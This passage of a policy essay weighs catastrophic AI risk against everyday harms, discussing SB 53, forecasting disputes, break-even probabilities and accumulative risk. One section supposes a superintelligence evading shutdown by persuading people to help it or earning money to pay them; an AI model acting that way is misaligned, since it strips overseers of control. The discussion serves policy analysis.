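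The last premise, about where the effort goes, is the hardest to establish, because a narrow scope isn't enough to prove bias. A fire department isn't biased against people with diabetes just because it doesn't treat them. *Astra* (2026), a classification of AI risks in India that is unrelated to OpenAI's model, has the opposite scope. It sorts harms from AI in areas such as schools and lending into 37 classes and excludes catastrophes as speculative, so it would also be biased if a narrow scope were proof. But *Astra* also excludes, as too speculative, the gradual loss of memory and critical reasoning that might follow if people let AI do their thinking for decades. California's law doesn't cover that harm either, because it is too slow, so two reasonable limits on scope can leave the same harm out.

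Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that limits like these affect research. If people define AI safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems, work on privacy or discrimination automatically gets lower priority, and governments are less likely to consult the people who do it. This is a plausible account of how academic fields work, but it doesn't include data on budgets.

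Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found eight kinds of risk in 383 papers on AI safety. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a model misreads a blurred image. The least common was undesirable behavior, which includes the problem of making an AI system accept correction. Academic research on safety therefore doesn't seem to neglect everyday faults. But the paper's search ended in November 2023 and used broad terms such as "robust", which would pick up a lot of ordinary engineering. It also missed most work without peer review, including much of what AI companies publish.

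### The defense of focusing on catastrophes

The defense also has three premises:

1. An AI catastrophe could cause losses that are vast, irreversible and without precedent.
2. People have to prevent such losses in advance, because they may not get a second chance.
3. Other institutions already handle smaller harms.

If these are true, special frameworks and laws for AI should concentrate on catastrophes.

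#### No accident record

Saying that AI could cause catastrophic losses leaves out how likely they are. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can justify a figure for the probability of human extinction caused by AI. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the past. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids without having seen one strike, because they can use thousands of small impacts and some physics to work out how frequency falls with size, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

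Counting the people AI has already killed wouldn't help much in estimating existential risk. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe current AI, while people are worried about future AI.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies greatly. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to change one another's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

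| Group | A quarter gave less than | Median | A quarter gave more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Skilled forecasters | Almost 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds, even though the organizers paid people for persuading others.

Forecasters' track records can't show whom to trust either. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second will call a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times as likely as it is. But such dangers come up so rarely that telling the two forecasters apart would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

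Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has the burden of proof. That principle is about when governments may use their power, not how dangerous AI is. One of their readers replied that a person who can't tell how likely a catastrophe is also can't be confident that preventing it is unnecessary.

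*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends forecasts because they let people check who has been right about AI's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for forecasts of progress, but being right about next year's models is weak evidence that someone is right about extinction. People may eventually learn more from smaller accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

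#### Prevention or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether governments have to stop a catastrophe before it starts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend making society more resilient, or better able to withstand an attack or accident. A hospital with backup generators and paper records can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, whether a teenager, a foreign government or an AI model launched it. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures to control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

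Their optimism depends partly on technology spreading slowly. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, on the World Bank's website, describe a big gap between AI models and useful products. Most companies need time to change how they work, which also gives governments time to adapt. But if a new model can help make a nerve agent, a single criminal could carry out an attack long before most businesses have found a use for the model.

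The essay describes what its authors see as the median outcome, without trying to give probabilities. A median forecast can be right even if the danger is serious. Hazard B, for instance, kills nobody in the median year. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain why people believe it, but would not show that it is wrong.

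*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes the disagreement as one between worldviews, each of which seems obviously true to the people who hold it. This would help explain why months of argument in the tournament changed so few minds.

How much proof a government needs also depends on what it wants to do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that restrictions based on harm nobody has yet seen need a stronger justification, especially if resilience would work instead. This is a good argument against banning a technology based on a guess, but a much weaker one against California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish their plans and report serious accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and these requirements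 could well qualify.

Another objection is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, sets out and tests this argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that nobody has to build such a system. Others have said that AI would depend on people for chips and electricity until the whole economy was automated, or that someone would notice the danger and switch the computers off.

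Swoboda and colleagues reply that these later chances to stop may be worthless, because a superintelligence might persuade people to help it or earn enough on financial markets to pay them. They agree that decisions made before anyone builds one could prevent a disaster. The argument is therefore a reason to have safety frameworks, since a company that doesn't test its models may miss the last good chance to stop without knowing it.

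They also examine the view that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness and malice, and that governments should therefore address those failings rather than worry about an AI takeover. If "human failings" includes every unforeseen mistake, the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance. Researchers may have to study how a takeover could happen to find out which failings matter most. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but readers can judge these replies on their merits.

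#### Who handles the smaller harms?

The claim that other institutions handle smaller harms is only partly true. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose, the family may be able to sue. A freelance writer who loses her clients to the same chatbot probably can't, and no safety regulator will step in. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that the field overlooks this kind of damage because of its attention to misuse and extinction. They cite a study which found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT came out, compared with jobs that are harder to automate. Posts for image-creation jobs fell by 17% after image generators appeared. These figures leave out what customers gained from cheaper writing and pictures, so they don't measure the total effect on people's welfare. Still, a threshold for single incidents would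 miss a loss spread over thousands of workers.

The existence of other institutions also doesn't show that they have enough money or staff. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction has drawn politicians away from present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The veto is weaker evidence now that California has passed SB 53, a law on such risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. An engineer who spends a month removing abusive text from training data may make a model less offensive without helping to prevent an AI takeover.

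Doubts about whether AI will cause extinction are no reason to neglect harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review one another's work, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws addressing these harms, since such laws can be justified without a forecast of extinction.

### The break-even probability

A government may not need an exact probability if it knows which probabilities would change its decision. Suppose AI causes a chronic harm that kills 1,000 people a year and could also cause a catastrophe that would kill a million. Their expected deaths are equal when

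annual probability × 1,000,000 = 1,000

so the break-even probability is 0.1%, or one in 1,000 each year. If the catastrophe is more likely than that, it has the higher expected toll.

The government still doesn't know where to spend its money, because no budget will eliminate either harm completely. It needs to know how much of each harm the same extra effort would prevent:

break-even probability = 0.1% × (share of chronic harm prevented ÷ share of catastrophe risk removed)

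| Chronic harm prevented | Catastrophe risk removed | Break-even annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.005% |

The two harms are the same in every row, but the break-even probability in the fourth row is 400 times that in the fifth. If the true probability is 0.4%, the catastrophe has 4,000 expected deaths a year, four times as many as the chronic harm. In the second row, the extra effort would save 500 people from the chronic harm or 400 from the catastrophe, so the government should spend it on the chronic harm, even though that is a much smaller problem.

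Dividing the money may be better still. Suppose the catastrophe's probability is 0.1%, and the first $10 million spent on either harm prevents 20% of it, while the next $10 million prevents only another 5%. Spending $20 million on the catastrophe would prevent 250 expected deaths a year, while spending $10 million on each harm would prevent 400. In this case, always putting either catastrophes or present harms first would prevent fewer expected deaths than splitting the money.

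Not knowing the probability makes the choice harder, but it isn't a reason to treat it as zero. If 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% seem equally plausible, the average is 0.37%, and the catastrophe would cause an expected 3,700 deaths a year. About 3,300 of those come from the 1% estimate. Someone who thinks 1% is absurd will expect a very different number of deaths, and there is no accident record to settle the disagreement.

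Larger catastrophes make this worse. If one would kill a billion people, the break-even probability falls to one in a million a year, and nobody can tell a chance that small from one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

### Why count 51 deaths and not 600?

California's law could count an attack that killed 51 people as a catastrophe but exclude 600 deaths in separate incidents where a model gave the wrong medical dose. This distinction needs a justification other than the risk of extinction, because humanity would recover from such an attack.

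The nerve agent attack may be a warning, because a model that helps someone kill 51 people might help the next person kill 50,000, while a dosing error is unlikely to escalate like that. This is a good reason for the law to list weapons and loss of control, but not for it to require more than 50 deaths in a single incident, since 12 attacks that killed 50 people each would be at least as alarming.

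The two harms also differ in how easily they can be attributed. Investigators could trace the nerve agent to one man and read his conversations with the model. But suppose 20,000 people a year were already dying from wrong doses before the model came out. An extra 600 deaths would raise the total by 3%, and in many cases nobody could tell whether the model had caused the death. That would make it hard to punish the company fairly, but it wouldn't change how many people died. Researchers face the same problem with coal pollution, and they still estimate how many people it kills.

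One reason to include wrong drug doses among the harms AI developers address is that their risk can be measured. A developer could ask its model 10,000 questions about doses before release and have pharmacists check the answers. If three were dangerous, and people asked 20 million such questions a year, the developer could expect about 6,000 dangerous answers a year. If one in ten of those killed someone, 600 people would die. All the inputs to this calculation would be fairly easy to obtain except the share of dangerous answers that kill someone. The risk of a catastrophe can't be estimated in the same way, because nobody can run 10,000 trials of one.

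The best justification for SB 53's focus on catastrophes is that medical regulators and the courts deal with wrong doses, while the law covers dangers that no other law was written for. It holds only if the regulators and courts do deal with the other harms, which someone would have to check for each kind of harm.

Legislators could instead count all the deaths that one fault in a model causes over a year. The wrong doses would then qualify, since they have a common cause. But a very small flaw in a model with hundreds of millions of users might cause more than 50 deaths, and the model might also save lives. If its good advice prevented 2,000 deaths, withdrawing it to prevent the 600 would result in 1,400 more deaths overall. A high yearly count would therefore be a better reason to report and fix a fault than to ban the model.

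### When small harms lead to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that chronic harms can cause a catastrophe, whereas the argument so far has treated the two as alternatives. The usual view is that an existential catastrophe would be what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "a single decisive event", such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh describes a second type, accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI harms add up or interact. Each harm makes society a little less able to recover, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

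The danger comes from the connections between failures. Suppose a country's power grid, banks and phone networks each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. Now suppose that a power failure gives the banks a 50% chance of failing, and that if both fail, the phone networks have a 50% chance of failing too. The chance of all three becomes at least

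0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%

or one in 400. Someone who studied each system separately would find the same 1% as before and might think nothing had changed.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated many jobs, fake videos have made people distrust the news, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and frightened people no longer believe official information. Riots spread, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

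One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example shows that disruption can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent. Connections can also help people recover, since a country that loses its harvest can import food.

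Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity a strength because it is more realistic than a story about one rogue machine, and calls for systems that watch for early signs of trouble. But a realistic theory can still be too vague to use. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to calculate accumulative risk or tell when it is becoming dangerous, so a legislature could not write a threshold for it today.

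The story also includes an event that existing rules cover, a cyberattack on three continents' power grids. The attack would easily pass OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and preventing it would prevent this particular collapse. But the rules mostly don't cover the earlier damage that made the blackout so hard to survive. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes keeping central oversight of the most advanced AI and adding a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

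If accumulative risk is real, it weakens both sides' arguments. Everyday harms may be part of the existential danger, so critics can't treat every concern about existential risk as a distraction from those harms. Defenders can't leave the everyday harms to other institutions if each institution sees only its own part of the problem.

### One field or two?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would end the division between the two kinds of work. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they would rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. They point out that a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained similar text. Researchers who work on one problem may therefore solve part of the other. They recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

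Someone worried about extinction might fear that this would take money away from the most important work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first, but only if it prevented more harm. They suspect it would not prevent more, though their proposal doesn't depend on that. The proposal also matches the break-even calculation, in which neither kind of harm automatically gets priority for funding.

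Nobody has the numbers needed to rank the projects. A committee could estimate how many wrong doses a new test would prevent, but it could only guess how far a study of deception in AI models would reduce the chance of an AI takeover. If it trusted only the firm numbers, it would fund the dosing test every time and neglect catastrophes because they are hard to measure. A separate budget for catastrophes would prevent that, though someone would still have to decide its size.

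Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give a more practical reason for broadening the field of AI safety. If people think it is only about extinction, those who doubt AI could cause extinction may oppose safety measures altogether. An engineer who finds talk of a takeover ridiculous might still be willing to help test whether a model gives the right dose or helps someone break into a hospital's computers.
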